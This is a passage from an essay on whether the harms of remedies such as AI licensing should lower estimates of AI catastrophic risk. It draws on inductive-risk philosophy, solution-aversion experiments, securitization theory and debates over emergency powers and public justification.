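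In earlier experiments by van Eemeren, Garssen and a colleague, ordinary people judged clear examples of the fallacy very unreasonable. Van Eemeren and Garssen think it persists in real discussions because speakers word it ambiguously. One such wording is "should not be seen as". For example, "AI should not be seen as a catastrophic threat, because that view leads to licensing" could be a claim about AI or advice about how to talk about AI, and the reason given supports only the advice. The label "normal technology" carries a similar risk because it is both a prediction and a prescription.

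The word "absurd" can also hide the fallacy. Someone might say that if AI were so dangerous, governments would have to inspect every large computer, which is absurd. If "absurd" means that governments would not have to do this, the argument is valid and the listener can check its premises. If it means that such inspections would be intolerable, the speaker is only wishing that the danger were small.

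### Inductive risk

The best defence of letting a remedy's cost affect belief in the danger starts from the fact that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that anyone who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be, he said, depends on how serious a mistake would be. A manufacturer should want to be surer that a drug is free of a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required, before setting off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. How serious a mistake would be is an ethical question, so he concluded that scientists make value judgments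 as part of their work. Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is on the evidence, rather than accept or reject it, and leave others to act on that probability. His main reason was that people may use one finding to make many decisions, and nobody can list them all in advance. A batch of vaccine that is very probably free of live virus may be safe enough to give to laboratory animals but not to children, so there is no single level of evidence at which a scientist should accept that "the batch is safe". Weather forecasters already work roughly this way. They announce a 30 percent chance of rain, and a farmer and a wedding planner can use that forecast to make different plans.

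Rudner anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 30 percent, he said, has accepted the hypothesis that 30 percent is the right figure, and so must again decide how much evidence is enough. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that a person can have a degree of confidence without accepting a further hypothesis about it. This seems right for an ideal reasoner who keeps track of every uncertainty, but working scientists make many yes-or-no choices before they have any probability to report.

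*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), by the philosopher of science Heather Douglas, discusses slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin. Pathologists examined the same slides three times between 1978 and 1990 and reported different numbers of tumours. A pathologist has to decide whether a borderline patch of cells counts as a tumour before anyone can calculate how the chemical affects the cancer rate. Counting the borderline cases makes false alarms more likely, and leaving them out makes it more likely that a carcinogen will look safe.

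In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas distinguishes two roles that values can play in scientists' choices. A value has a *direct role* when it is the reason for a choice. Douglas accepts this when scientists decide what to study or whether an experiment is ethical, but not when they decide what the evidence shows. A value has an *indirect role* when it helps determine how much uncertainty to tolerate, given the consequences of a mistake. Douglas accepts the indirect role at every stage of research. A pathologist testing a chemical may count doubtful tumours because overlooking a carcinogen could kill people, but not out of a desire to have the chemical banned.

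### What a costly remedy may change

If licensing would do great harm, a government may reasonably demand stronger evidence of danger before requiring licenses. A person can consistently think that AI could cause a catastrophe and that the evidence is too weak to justify licensing. But it would be a mistake to lower their estimate of the danger because licensing would be harmful.

The same reasoning also supports the other side. Wrongly rejecting a hypothesis can do harm, and for a mass-casualty attack that harm would be enormous. Under Rudner's principle, a government should therefore ask for more evidence because licensing does harm, and for less because inaction might let many people die. The probability at which action is justified depends on both harms, and it differs from one policy to the next. A one percent chance of a terrible attack might easily justify screening DNA orders but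 be far too low to justify a ban on open weights.

So how much evidence people need before they can say "AI could cause a catastrophe" depends on the context. The word "could" also makes the claim weak, since even a small probability is enough for it to be true. Much of the disagreement over it may be about whether the evidence justifies some policy that the speakers have in mind but haven't named. Saying "the evidence doesn't justify licensing" is clearer than saying "the risk isn't real", and it lets a defender of licensing respond.

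Douglas's point about borderline cases creates a practical problem for anyone who wants to keep costs out of the probability. Suppose testers ask a model 200 questions about pathogens. They agree that ten of its answers would help an attacker and 160 would not, but are unsure about the other 30. The share of dangerous answers is 5 percent if they count the doubtful ones as harmless and 20 percent if they count them as dangerous. Testers will tend to report the lower figure if they worry about needless licensing and the higher one if they worry about missing a danger.

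If officials then demand extra evidence because licensing is costly, they count that cost twice, once in the grading and once in the decision. Testers can avoid this by publishing both figures or by fixing the grading rule before they see any answers. The National Research Council gave agencies similar advice about fixing the assumptions behind their risk estimates in advance. Jeffrey's division of labour works better when experts also report the results their other possible choices would have produced.

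### When there is no well-founded probability

Jeffrey's scheme requires a probability that experts can pass on to the people who decide. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no such probability exists for AI risks. A probability can rest on a record of similar events, as when an insurer sets a price from past car accidents, or on a precise model, as in poker. They find neither for AI catastrophes, which leaves only forecasters' personal judgments, and these often differ by orders of magnitude. They add that the effects of policies are also very uncertain, including whether a given policy would help or hurt.

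A forecaster may object that personal judgments have some value. People can test a forecaster's record on questions that resolve sooner, and a government that declines to act behaves as if the probability were too low to justify action, even if nobody estimates it. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that refusing to estimate is neutral. It gives less reason to trust a particular figure for an unprecedented event, because a forecaster with a good record on elections or benchmark scores may be less accurate there.

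If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, cost should have more influence on what people do. Suppose informed people put the chance of some catastrophe anywhere between 0.01 and 10 percent. A measure that costs so little that it would be worthwhile even at 0.01 percent is easy to approve without settling the dispute. A measure that is worthwhile only above 1 percent remains in dispute. The less a remedy costs, the less its case depends on a probability that nobody can pin down. The essay gives similar advice, which is to prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. It also requires a stronger justification for restricting freedom than for spending on defences, but that is a claim about what a government may legitimately do, not about how likely a catastrophe is.

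The lack of a reliable probability does not show that the danger is small. Without good grounds for an estimate, 0.01 percent is as unsupported as 10 percent. Someone who dismisses every estimate as guesswork and then calls the danger negligible has also made an estimate, and it needs the same kind of support.

The advice to prefer robust policies also applies to the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor favour. Most of their categories of resilience measures, which cover steps such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help whatever AI turns out to be. But they admit that one category, which includes promoting competition through open model releases, would help if AI is normal but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing it cautiously for now and being ready to change course. Since nobody can recall open weights, changing course may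 not undo much. By their own standard, adopting the measures in this category requires a positive reason to think that AI is normal, just as adopting nonproliferation requires a positive reason to think that it isn't.

Another possible rule for choosing without probabilities is to avoid the worst outcome, which on most lists is catastrophe. This rule favours restriction only if restriction couldn't itself make a catastrophe more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor think it could, in which case either choice could lead to the worst outcome and the rule gives no reason to prefer one. Choosing between them then requires better evidence, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. They note, for example, how little anyone knows about how malicious people actually use AI. Such research is more valuable when the remedy is harmful, because a mistake in either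 direction would then do serious harm.

### Solution aversion

Philosophers can show that a remedy's cost is no evidence about a danger, but not whether the cost affects people's belief in the danger. The psychologists Campbell and Kay (2014) argued in *Solution Aversion* that it often does. They wanted to explain why Republicans in the United States doubt climate science more than Democrats do. They hypothesized that Republicans doubt climate change because they dislike the remedies people usually propose for it.

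They ran four studies, three on the environment and one on crime. *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), an announcement from the researchers' university, Duke, describes the main experiment. Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century. They then evaluated a policy response to the warming. Some read a policy that emphasized a carbon tax or other regulation, while others read one that emphasized the free market, such as innovation in green technology. The researchers also asked participants whether they believed temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said.

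Among Republicans, 22 percent of those who had read about regulation did, compared with 55 percent of those who had read about the free market. The policy made no difference to Democrats' beliefs, which fits the hypothesis if they found neither remedy threatening.

The study of crime tested for the same effect among liberals. Participants considered violent home break-ins, along with a proposal either to loosen or to tighten gun laws. When the proposal was to loosen them, people with more liberal views on gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen. This suggests that anyone who strongly dislikes a particular remedy may have the bias, not only conservatives or people who distrust science. In debates about AI, that may include people who dislike open weights or free markets.

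The experiments were small. Duke University reports 120 to 188 participants, so each group probably contained a few dozen people after the split by party and policy. If thirty Republicans had read each version, the difference of 33 percentage points would have a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 10 to 56 points.

The comparison also doesn't show which policy changed people's minds. Reading about a carbon tax may have made Republicans more doubtful about climate change, or reading about the free market may have made them more willing to believe in it. Distinguishing these explanations would require a group that read about no policy. The participants may also have reasoned more sensibly than the term "solution aversion" implies. If a text recommends a carbon tax, a Republican may infer that a political opponent wrote it and trust its figures less. That would be a judgment about the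 source, but it would produce the same answers as wishful thinking about the climate.

### Evidence from other experiments

Surveys alone can't show how common the effect is, because a correlation between doubting a problem and opposing its remedy doesn't show which causes the other. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that belief in climate change strongly predicted support for a climate policy, either a carbon tax or a market in emission permits. The link held among 458 Democrats, 165 independents and 433 Republicans, and was somewhat stronger for Republicans than for Democrats. But the researchers pointed out that people may oppose the policy because they doubt the problem, or doubt the problem because they oppose the policy.

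A larger experiment gave some support to the idea that a more agreeable remedy makes people more open to evidence. In *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2012) studied 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. They kept the scientific information about climate change the same but told some participants about geoengineering, deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, as a supplement to cutting emissions. These participants were less divided along cultural lines over whether the science was valid. They were also slightly more concerned about the climate than a control group, although some researchers had expected news of a technical fix to make people worry less.

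Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, objected that the experiment's text about geoengineering did not match mainstream scientific opinion. This weakens the experiment as a guide to communication, since an honest account might not have the same effect. It is less damaging to the psychological claim, because people who respond to an exaggerated account of a remedy still let the remedy affect their beliefs about the problem.

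Other experiments found little effect. McCright et al. (2016) presented action on climate change to Americans as an economic opportunity, a matter of national security, a Christian duty or a benefit to public health. None of these framings had much effect on belief in climate change. The economic one is the closest to Campbell and Kay's free-market policy, and if changing the remedy could move Republicans' beliefs by 33 points, one would expect it to have some effect. However, many participants also read a message denying climate change, which lowered belief, especially among conservatives. An appealing remedy may raise belief only when people don't also hear from opponents.

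The most direct challenge to motivated belief in general comes from a survey of about 4,000 American adults by the economists Lasse Stötzer and Florian Zimmermann. One group had to divide 20 dollars between two organizations that fight climate change, while another group could keep the money. Nearly half of those who could keep it did, which gave them a motive to decide that climate change isn't a serious problem. Yet having the option did not make people more likely to deny climate change. The University of Bonn (2024), where Zimmermann works, suggests that denial may instead be part of some groups' political identity.

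That experiment tested a small, private financial motive rather than hostility to a policy, so it doesn't refute Campbell and Kay. But it makes their result harder to treat as one instance of a general law that people believe whatever suits them. The evidence as a whole suggests that a disliked remedy can lower belief in a problem, at least sometimes and on politically charged subjects, but nobody has established how large or common the effect is.

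Searches turn up no experiment that changes the proposed remedy for AI's dangers and measures belief in those dangers. The closest one, by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, changed the warnings people read. In 2025 the University of Zurich reported their finding that people who read about AI as a catastrophic threat remained just as worried about its present harms. Concern about one danger therefore need not reduce concern about another, but the experiment did not test whether the prospect of licensing makes people doubt either danger.

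The missing experiment would be simple to run. Researchers could give all participants the same evidence about AI-assisted bioterrorism, then tell one group that the remedy is licensing, a second that it is DNA screening, and a third nothing about remedies. They would then ask how likely an attack is over the next ten years if governments do nothing new. Without that condition, participants who read about DNA screening might give a lower figure because they expect screening to work. Researchers would also need to ask participants beforehand what they think of licensing and open weights, since opinions on these are less closely tied to party affiliation than opinions on carbon taxes.

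### Exaggerating a danger to get a remedy

Favouring a remedy could just as easily lead someone to overestimate the danger. Someone who already wants tighter control of technology companies has a reason to welcome alarming forecasts, and a company that expects to get a licence easily may gain from rules that keep its competitors out. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) accuse people who warn of AI catastrophe of something like this. They define a "technopanic" as an intense public, political and academic reaction to a technology, and collect extreme statements about AI from 2023 and 2024 as evidence of one.

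A person who thinks AI may kill everyone will sound extreme whether the belief rests on evidence or on a liking for regulation, so collecting extreme quotations can't reveal bias. Researchers would have to show that people's estimates of the danger rise when they like the remedy. Thierer and Barkley, who allege this bias, work for policy institutes that favour light regulation of technology, so solution aversion could explain their doubts as easily as enthusiasm for regulation could explain the other side's fears.

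Campbell and Kay's result may partly reflect this bias. Of the Republicans who read about a free-market remedy, 55 percent accepted the warming forecast, and some of them may have found the problem more believable because they liked the remedy. An advocate of breaking up large companies may similarly overestimate the danger that AI will concentrate power. Someone who sells open models has reasons to exaggerate both the harms of restricting them and their benefits for defence.

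A person's interests can be relevant evidence when others have to rely on that person's word. If a company says that its secret tests reveal a terrible danger, and also proposes a rule that would protect its market, outsiders should trust the statement less than the same statement from someone with nothing to gain. Once the company publishes the tests and others repeat them, its motives hardly matter. Skeptics can therefore legitimately cite the interests of people who warn of a danger as a reason to trust their testimony less, but this argument weakens as more of the evidence becomes public.

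### How to recognize a biased estimate

A simple way to check whether dislike of a remedy is affecting a risk estimate is to imagine a different remedy and see whether the estimate changes. Someone who puts the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic at one in ten thousand can imagine that scientists have just invented a cheap air filter that would stop it, making licensing unnecessary. Their estimate for a world without the filter should still be one in ten thousand. If one in a hundred now seems more plausible, their dislike of licensing probably lowered the first estimate. People who favour licensing can run the check in reverse by imagining that the best defence against the same attack is to publish more model weights for defenders to use.

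The check works better when people write down their estimate before anyone mentions a policy, because it is hard to forget a remedy once it has come up. They should also say what the estimate assumes. If it includes the effects of a new safeguard, it ought to change when the safeguard changes, and such a change isn't a sign of bias.

A reader can apply a similar check to a text by crossing out every sentence about policy. If the remaining sentences still support the conclusion that the danger is small, the argument doesn't depend on the author's dislike of a remedy, though that dislike may still have influenced the author. Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's case that AI is a normal technology passes this check, because it concerns how organizations adopt technology and how people can control it. Their passage on bioterror is weaker without its policy sentences, because it relies partly on a claim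 about where the best defences lie. Replacing "should be seen as" with "is" can also reveal a factual claim supported only by a claim about policy.

Uneven standards of proof are another warning sign. A skeptic may dismiss AI-assisted bioterrorism because it has never killed anyone, yet accept that licensing will leave two companies in charge of public debate because the story is plausible. A defender of restriction may do the reverse, treating a chain of assumptions about escaped AI as a serious forecast while asking for proof that licensing has ever harmed competition. Different remedies can justify different thresholds for acting, but anyone comparing the sizes of two dangers has to judge the evidence for both by the same standard.

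Another check is to ask what findings would change the estimate, and whether such findings have changed it in the past. Someone who expects models to be useless to terrorists should become more worried if a careful trial shows that novices do much better with a model's help, and someone who expects models to be useful should become less worried if the trial shows no such improvement. If an estimate doesn't change with the evidence but changes whenever a new bill reaches the legislature, the person making it is probably reacting to the bill rather than to the danger.

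A biased person can still be right. If a critic of licensing hates regulation, or a worried researcher would welcome it, that is a reason to check the person's evidence more carefully, but not to believe the opposite. Estimates that run against a person's own policy preferences deserve some extra weight, because this bias can't explain them. Toner, for instance, takes AI-assisted attacks seriously while opposing indefinite nonproliferation. A low estimate of catastrophe would deserve the same extra weight if it came from someone who wanted AI companies licensed for other reasons.

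## Whether the political effects of calling a danger the greatest should count

When an institute or a government agency publishes a ranking of AI risks, legislators quote it, journalists put the top entry in a headline, and officials who want new powers cite it as a reason to have them. A skeptic can therefore accept that the harms of licensing are no evidence of how dangerous terrorists or runaway models are, and still object that publicly naming catastrophe as the greatest danger does harm by making licensing, secrecy and surveillance easier to impose. This objection applies even if the claim may be true and well supported, unlike the argument from inductive risk, which concerns how much evidence a claim needs.

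### How naming a threat can justify emergency powers

In their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described how a leader who calls something a threat to the nation's survival can change what the government may do about it. They called this process *securitization*. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that the theory builds on the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that people sometimes change the world by speaking, as a bride does when she marries by saying "I do".

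An issue may start outside politics. Once it attracts attention it becomes political, and legislators debate it, vote money for it and answer to critics. Securitization takes it out of that process. A *securitizing actor*, usually someone in authority such as a minister, declares an urgent threat to the survival of a *referent object*, which is something with an accepted claim to survive, such as a state, a religious community or the climate. The actor then argues that normal procedures cannot cope and asks for emergency measures. This is a *securitizing move*. It succeeds if the relevant audience, which may be the public or a small elite, accepts both the threat and the need for exceptional measures.

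For example, a president might announce that a new model could help terrorists kill millions of citizens, and order its developer to withdraw it without waiting for a law. If Congress and the public accept this, the securitization has succeeded, whether or not the model was dangerous.

The size of a danger doesn't determine whether it goes through this process. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorist attacks, as Critical Legal Thinking points out, but only terrorism has served to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights. The theory's founders were wary of the process and, according to E-International Relations, thought people should see security "as a negative, as a failure" of normal politics. Some of their critics, however, think the climate crisis is so dire that governments should securitize it to mobilize enough resources.

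A ranking of AI risks is only part of a securitizing move. It identifies a threat, but ordering threats by size doesn't show that the threat is urgent or that ordinary law can't deal with it. Somebody in authority has to add those claims and persuade an audience. The skeptic's objection is therefore stronger against a statement like "AI is an existential emergency" than against a table that ranks bioterrorism first. It is strongest where a law attaches powers to the ranking, for instance by letting an agency bypass the legislature to deal with whatever danger it ranks first. Publishing the ranking would then also be a decision to invoke those powers, so the agency would have to weigh the harm they might do.

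### When protection becomes the greater danger

The fear that people will accept tyranny as protection from catastrophe is older than the debate about AI models. The economist Bryan Caplan set it out in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks. In a 2008 Econlib post that quotes the chapter, he gives a 5 percent probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He is especially frightened by a scenario in which "overblown doomsday worries" become the rationale for a world government, which then turns totalitarian.

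A world government would be worse than earlier tyrannies because it might never end. In a 2005 outline of the chapter for Econlib, Caplan wrote that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes was that they did not last very long. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, explains that a global one might last because it would have no foreign rival to overthrow it, and its subjects could not see people living better across a border, as those in the Soviet bloc could.

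Caplan says his figure of 5 percent in a thousand years is a personal guess. Spread evenly, it comes to about half a percent per century, and it covers every route to a totalitarian world government, including ones unrelated to warnings about catastrophe. The share that one more ranking of AI risks could add must be very small. It isn't negligible, though, because the harm would be immense and the good a ranking does may also depend on a small chance of changing policy. Caplan accepts this kind of arithmetic and reckons that a book chapter with a one-in-a-million chance of eliminating a $70 billion risk is worth $70,000. But he also says he has never lost a night's sleep over the possibility that campaigns against global warming or asteroids will end in totalitarianism.

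He argues from history that governments have tended to underrate moderation and inaction. Countries that "did nothing" about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich, while many that waged total war on it starved. This is a good warning against grand economic plans but weaker evidence about pandemics, because economic growth reduces poverty even if nobody plans it, and nothing comparable eliminates an engineered pathogen.

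The best-known argument that catastrophe could justify extreme state powers is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest grey (moderately harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, but the urn may contain one. As an example, Bostrom imagines a world in which anybody could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

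Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

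If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true, general protection requires extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software alerts human officers to anything suspicious.

He heavily qualifies his case for such measures. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it's false. He says it gives a *pro tanto* reason for more surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. He leaves most of the drawbacks for others to discuss, warns readers not to infer that they are weak, and offers no judgment on the overall balance. The surveillance he has in mind would suppress only acts that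 nearly everyone strongly condemns. He suggests it might be prudent to start with milder measures, such as tracking key biological materials, checking the backgrounds of staff in some laboratories and improving air filters.

Bostrom also considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and concedes that it would be risky even if nobody intended to switch on the rest. But he thinks a careful project begun in calm times might make tyranny less likely by preventing a cruder project that a government would otherwise start in a panic. He doesn't estimate how likely either outcome is.

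Two researchers who study existential risk have made the most direct criticism of such proposals. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, a revised version of a 2021 paper, describe extreme policing and surveillance as Bostrom's "preferred solution". His article doesn't say this. A summary box on its first page states that a general defence against easily made weapons of mass destruction would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", and Bostrom's refusal to pass an overall judgment comes many pages later. The misreading is still some evidence for the skeptics, because a minister's speechwriter can miss the same qualifications that two specialists missed.

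Cremer and Kemp use the term *response risk* for the danger that a response to a threat will do more harm than good. They borrow the idea from climate science, where the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change treats responses as one component of risk. They also describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use a crisis to reassert their authority. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and its provisions came to support a large surveillance network. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, after the researchers controlled for each disaster's severity and size. That could mean that emergency powers cause deaths, or that governments use them in disasters that are worse in ways the researchers didn't control for.

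The Patriot Act and those disaster measures followed real catastrophes, not forecasts. People who fear emergency powers therefore have a strong reason to want attacks prevented. A candid ranking that leads to better screening of DNA orders might spare a country both a pandemic and the surveillance that would follow it.

Nuclear weapons are a better example for the skeptics, because governments reacted to a catastrophe that hadn't happened yet. As Cremer and Kemp recount, the threat of sudden war led the United States to give the president sole power to launch its weapons and to build an unprecedented system of military secrecy. According to Bostrom, all sides accepted that the threat was real, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Agreement on the danger thus did more to increase the power of a few officials than to remove the danger. Bostrom draws the opposite lesson,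 because he thinks disarmament stalled for lack of a global institution strong enough to enforce it.

Cremer and Kemp criticize emergency powers but support considering restrictions on technology. They ask why so few people in their field consider bans and moratoriums on dangerous technologies, and they cite the 1976 convention against the military use of weather modification as a ban that seems to have worked. They would rather stop a dangerous technology than monitor everyone who might misuse it. They also want scholars to be truthful about uncertainty, consider the worst that their advice could lead to, and submit drastic proposals to democratic decision. Scholars could do all of this without publishing a lower estimate of a danger.

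### Thompson's challenge and the three marks of an extraordinary intervention

Derek Thompson's essay of May 2026 shows how a description of AI can turn into a case for new government powers. Thompson admires *AI as Normal Technology* and agrees with much of it about jobs. But he takes seriously the possibility that AI systems will soon build better AI systems, and cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's forecast of a 60 percent chance that this will happen by 2028. He says that cars changed the world but did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. He also worries about risks that emerge from models and that developers did not foresee. He concludes that AI is abnormal, and says that treating it as abnormal "compels" the government to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

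The word "compels" is too strong. Even if AI is as strange and dangerous as Thompson believes, a ban on sales wouldn't necessarily make people safer. That depends on whether others could get the same ability elsewhere and what defenders would lose. Thompson could answer that when a danger is large and hard to foresee, a government has to act before it knows the answer. This is a serious argument for acting early, but it doesn't show that restricting companies is the best early action.

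In their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that Thompson doesn't define extraordinary action, and they offer three marks of it:

1. It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harms that someone anticipates and nobody has yet demonstrated. It is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive alternative would work.
2. It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm. A rule against releasing a model burdens its developer and honest users in order to stop a few criminals.
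3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

The marks come in degrees, and an intervention need not have all of them. The more it has, the stronger its justification must be. A call for developers to voluntarily have their models tested before release ranks low on this scale, while the export controls that the White House placed on two Anthropic models a month after the essay appeared would probably rank high.

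Narayanan and Kapoor also make a slippery-slope argument. They argue that as AI becomes cheaper to build, a government that wants to keep an ability scarce must keep adding restrictions, so anyone who proposes the first one should say where the restrictions would stop. They add that AI won't be the last powerful digital technology with both good and bad uses, so powers adopted for AI would probably become permanent.

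Their historical examples give this argument mixed support. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. In another case, the government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive decisions later reversed those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But in a third case, terrorist attacks with dynamite led to an expansion of FBI surveillance that the country has largely accepted.

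The argument is strongest against a policy with no natural end, such as keeping an ability away from terrorists forever. A 90-day delay in a model's release while hospitals patch their software has an end date, although an official can extend it. A good answer to Narayanan and Kapoor's question would include the end date, the purpose and who must agree to any extension.

The essay's explanation of why governments like extraordinary measures may be its most useful part for judging a ranking. Strengthening society's defences requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and local governments to work together, and American government is bad at this. An order to a few AI companies needs only the executive branch, and it is morally satisfying because the burden falls on the companies that created the risk. So the skeptics' worry about political effects applies even if a ranking mentions no remedy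 and nobody wants to be a tyrant, because officials who want to be seen to act on the top entry have a reason to choose restriction.

### Restrictions that reasonable people reject

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Philosophers call this requirement *public justification*. Spending money on vaccines usually meets it more easily than forbidding someone to publish a model. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can quantify the harm of violating the principle, and so doubt that a cost-benefit calculation can account for it. They report that many of the scholars who opposed a California AI safety bill were motivated by this principle and thought the state was exceeding its authority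 on the basis of premises they did not share.

Read literally, the principle rules out too much. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the supervision of medical devices by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a sensible limit on risky technology. Yet some reasonable people think informed patients should be free to buy a device that the FDA hasn't approved. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend better screening of synthetic DNA orders. If the law made screening compulsory, a biologist who considers AI-assisted bioterrorism a fantasy could reasonably object to the delay and the loss of privacy.

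Applying their three marks to such precautions shows what else matters.

| Measure | Precautionary? | Burdens people not responsible? | Bypasses normal process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA approval of medical devices | Partly, since earlier devices have injured patients | Mainly the maker, but also patients who wait | No |
| Curbs on trading after the Flash Crash of 2010 | No | Yes, all traders | No |
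| Compulsory screening of DNA orders, passed by a legislature | Yes | Yes, suppliers and honest biologists | No |
| Licensing of AI models, passed by a legislature | Yes | Yes, developers and honest users | No |
| Emergency order to withdraw a model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Compulsory DNA screening and statutory licensing get the same answers in the table. If one is acceptable and the other isn't, the reason must be something outside the table, such as how heavy the burden is, how well the measure works, or whether there is a milder alternative. Screening delays some orders, while licensing could keep a company out of the market altogether. Comparing the measures this way requires weighing benefits against burdens, which the appeal to principle was supposed to avoid.

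A more workable reading of the principle would require a restriction to serve a *purpose* that all reasonable citizens can accept, and leave disputes about the evidence to legislatures and courts. Preventing mass murder is such a purpose, but enforcing a religious doctrine or ensuring that trillions of digital people will one day exist is not. On this reading, a legislature may require licenses for AI models to prevent bioterrorism even though some citizens doubt the forecasts, provided it has evidence to show them and they can vote it out. Narayanan and Kapoor could object that this lets a government restrict almost anything by claiming to save lives. Requiring stronger evidence for precautionary restrictions, as they propose, would partly address that concern.

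The principle also leaves out people who object to being exposed to a danger. Someone who thinks that publishing a certain model will probably lead to a massacre can reasonably reject a policy of letting everyone have it. Liberals often reply that the state needs a special justification for what it does to people, but not for what it fails to prevent. That reply is respectable but controversial, so reasonable people can reject it too.

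Every version of public justification limits what a state may force people to do, but ranking dangers doesn't force anyone to do anything. A person can believe that catastrophe is the greatest danger from AI, publish that belief, and still hold that no government may use it to justify licensing models.

### Honest rankings and their effects

Suppose an analyst understates a risk for fear that a higher estimate would lead to licensing. The analyst believes that an AI-assisted attack has a 1 percent chance of happening in the next decade and would do $100 billion of damage. DNA screening would cost $500 million over the decade and prevent 80 percent of such attacks, for an expected benefit of $800 million. But the analyst publishes a chance of 0.5 percent, so the government calculates a benefit of only $400 million and cancels the screening. Licensing may still go ahead, since its supporters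 have their own estimates.

Changing the risk estimate because of its political effects would also mislead people who use it for other decisions. A hospital deciding how many masks to store needs to know how likely an attack is, and so does a foreign government with no plans to introduce licensing.

The practice would also be hard to keep secret. Once readers suspect it, some will adjust the published numbers upwards, by different amounts, and others will ignore them. Even an honest finding that some danger is small would no longer reassure them. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* criticizes how physicists assessed the chance that their experiments would cause a disaster. It warns that flawed assessments make all scientists less credible on questions of risk and public debate less informed. The paper predicts these effects rather than measuring them, and it is discussing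 mistakes, but readers are unlikely to be more forgiving of deliberate distortion.

Overstating a danger for political effect is just as tempting as understating it. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, the writer Sebastian Mallaby says that people who want radical government action tend to exaggerate the problem and then understate how hard it is to design a good policy. He compares some warnings about AI with the economist Jeffrey Sachs's campaign for development aid, which in his view overstated both how badly off poor countries were and how much aid could fix. If both sides adjusted their estimates for political effect, readers would learn what each side wants but little about the danger.

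An analyst who fears a harmful reaction can instead state the danger candidly and oppose the remedy in the same document. Toner, for example, warns of AI-assisted attacks but opposes indefinite nonproliferation. What happened to Bostrom's qualifications suggests that the opposition needs to be as prominent as the warning. "AI-assisted bioterrorism ranks first, and the best response is to screen DNA orders" is harder to misuse than a ranking with a caveat in its final pages. A warning about a danger that could end civilization doesn't have to come with a demand for emergency powers. In 2008, a commenter on Caplan's post pointed out that people worried about asteroids were asking for a few tens of millions of dollars for telescopes and computers.

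People who rank AI risks can consider political effects when deciding how to phrase a ranking, when to release it and what to recommend alongside it, though careful wording won't always work because an official can quote half a sentence. If there is a substantial chance of a government using AI risk as a pretext to seize power, that danger can have its own place on the list, where readers can examine the estimate. They couldn't check it if it were hidden inside a reduced figure for bioterrorism.

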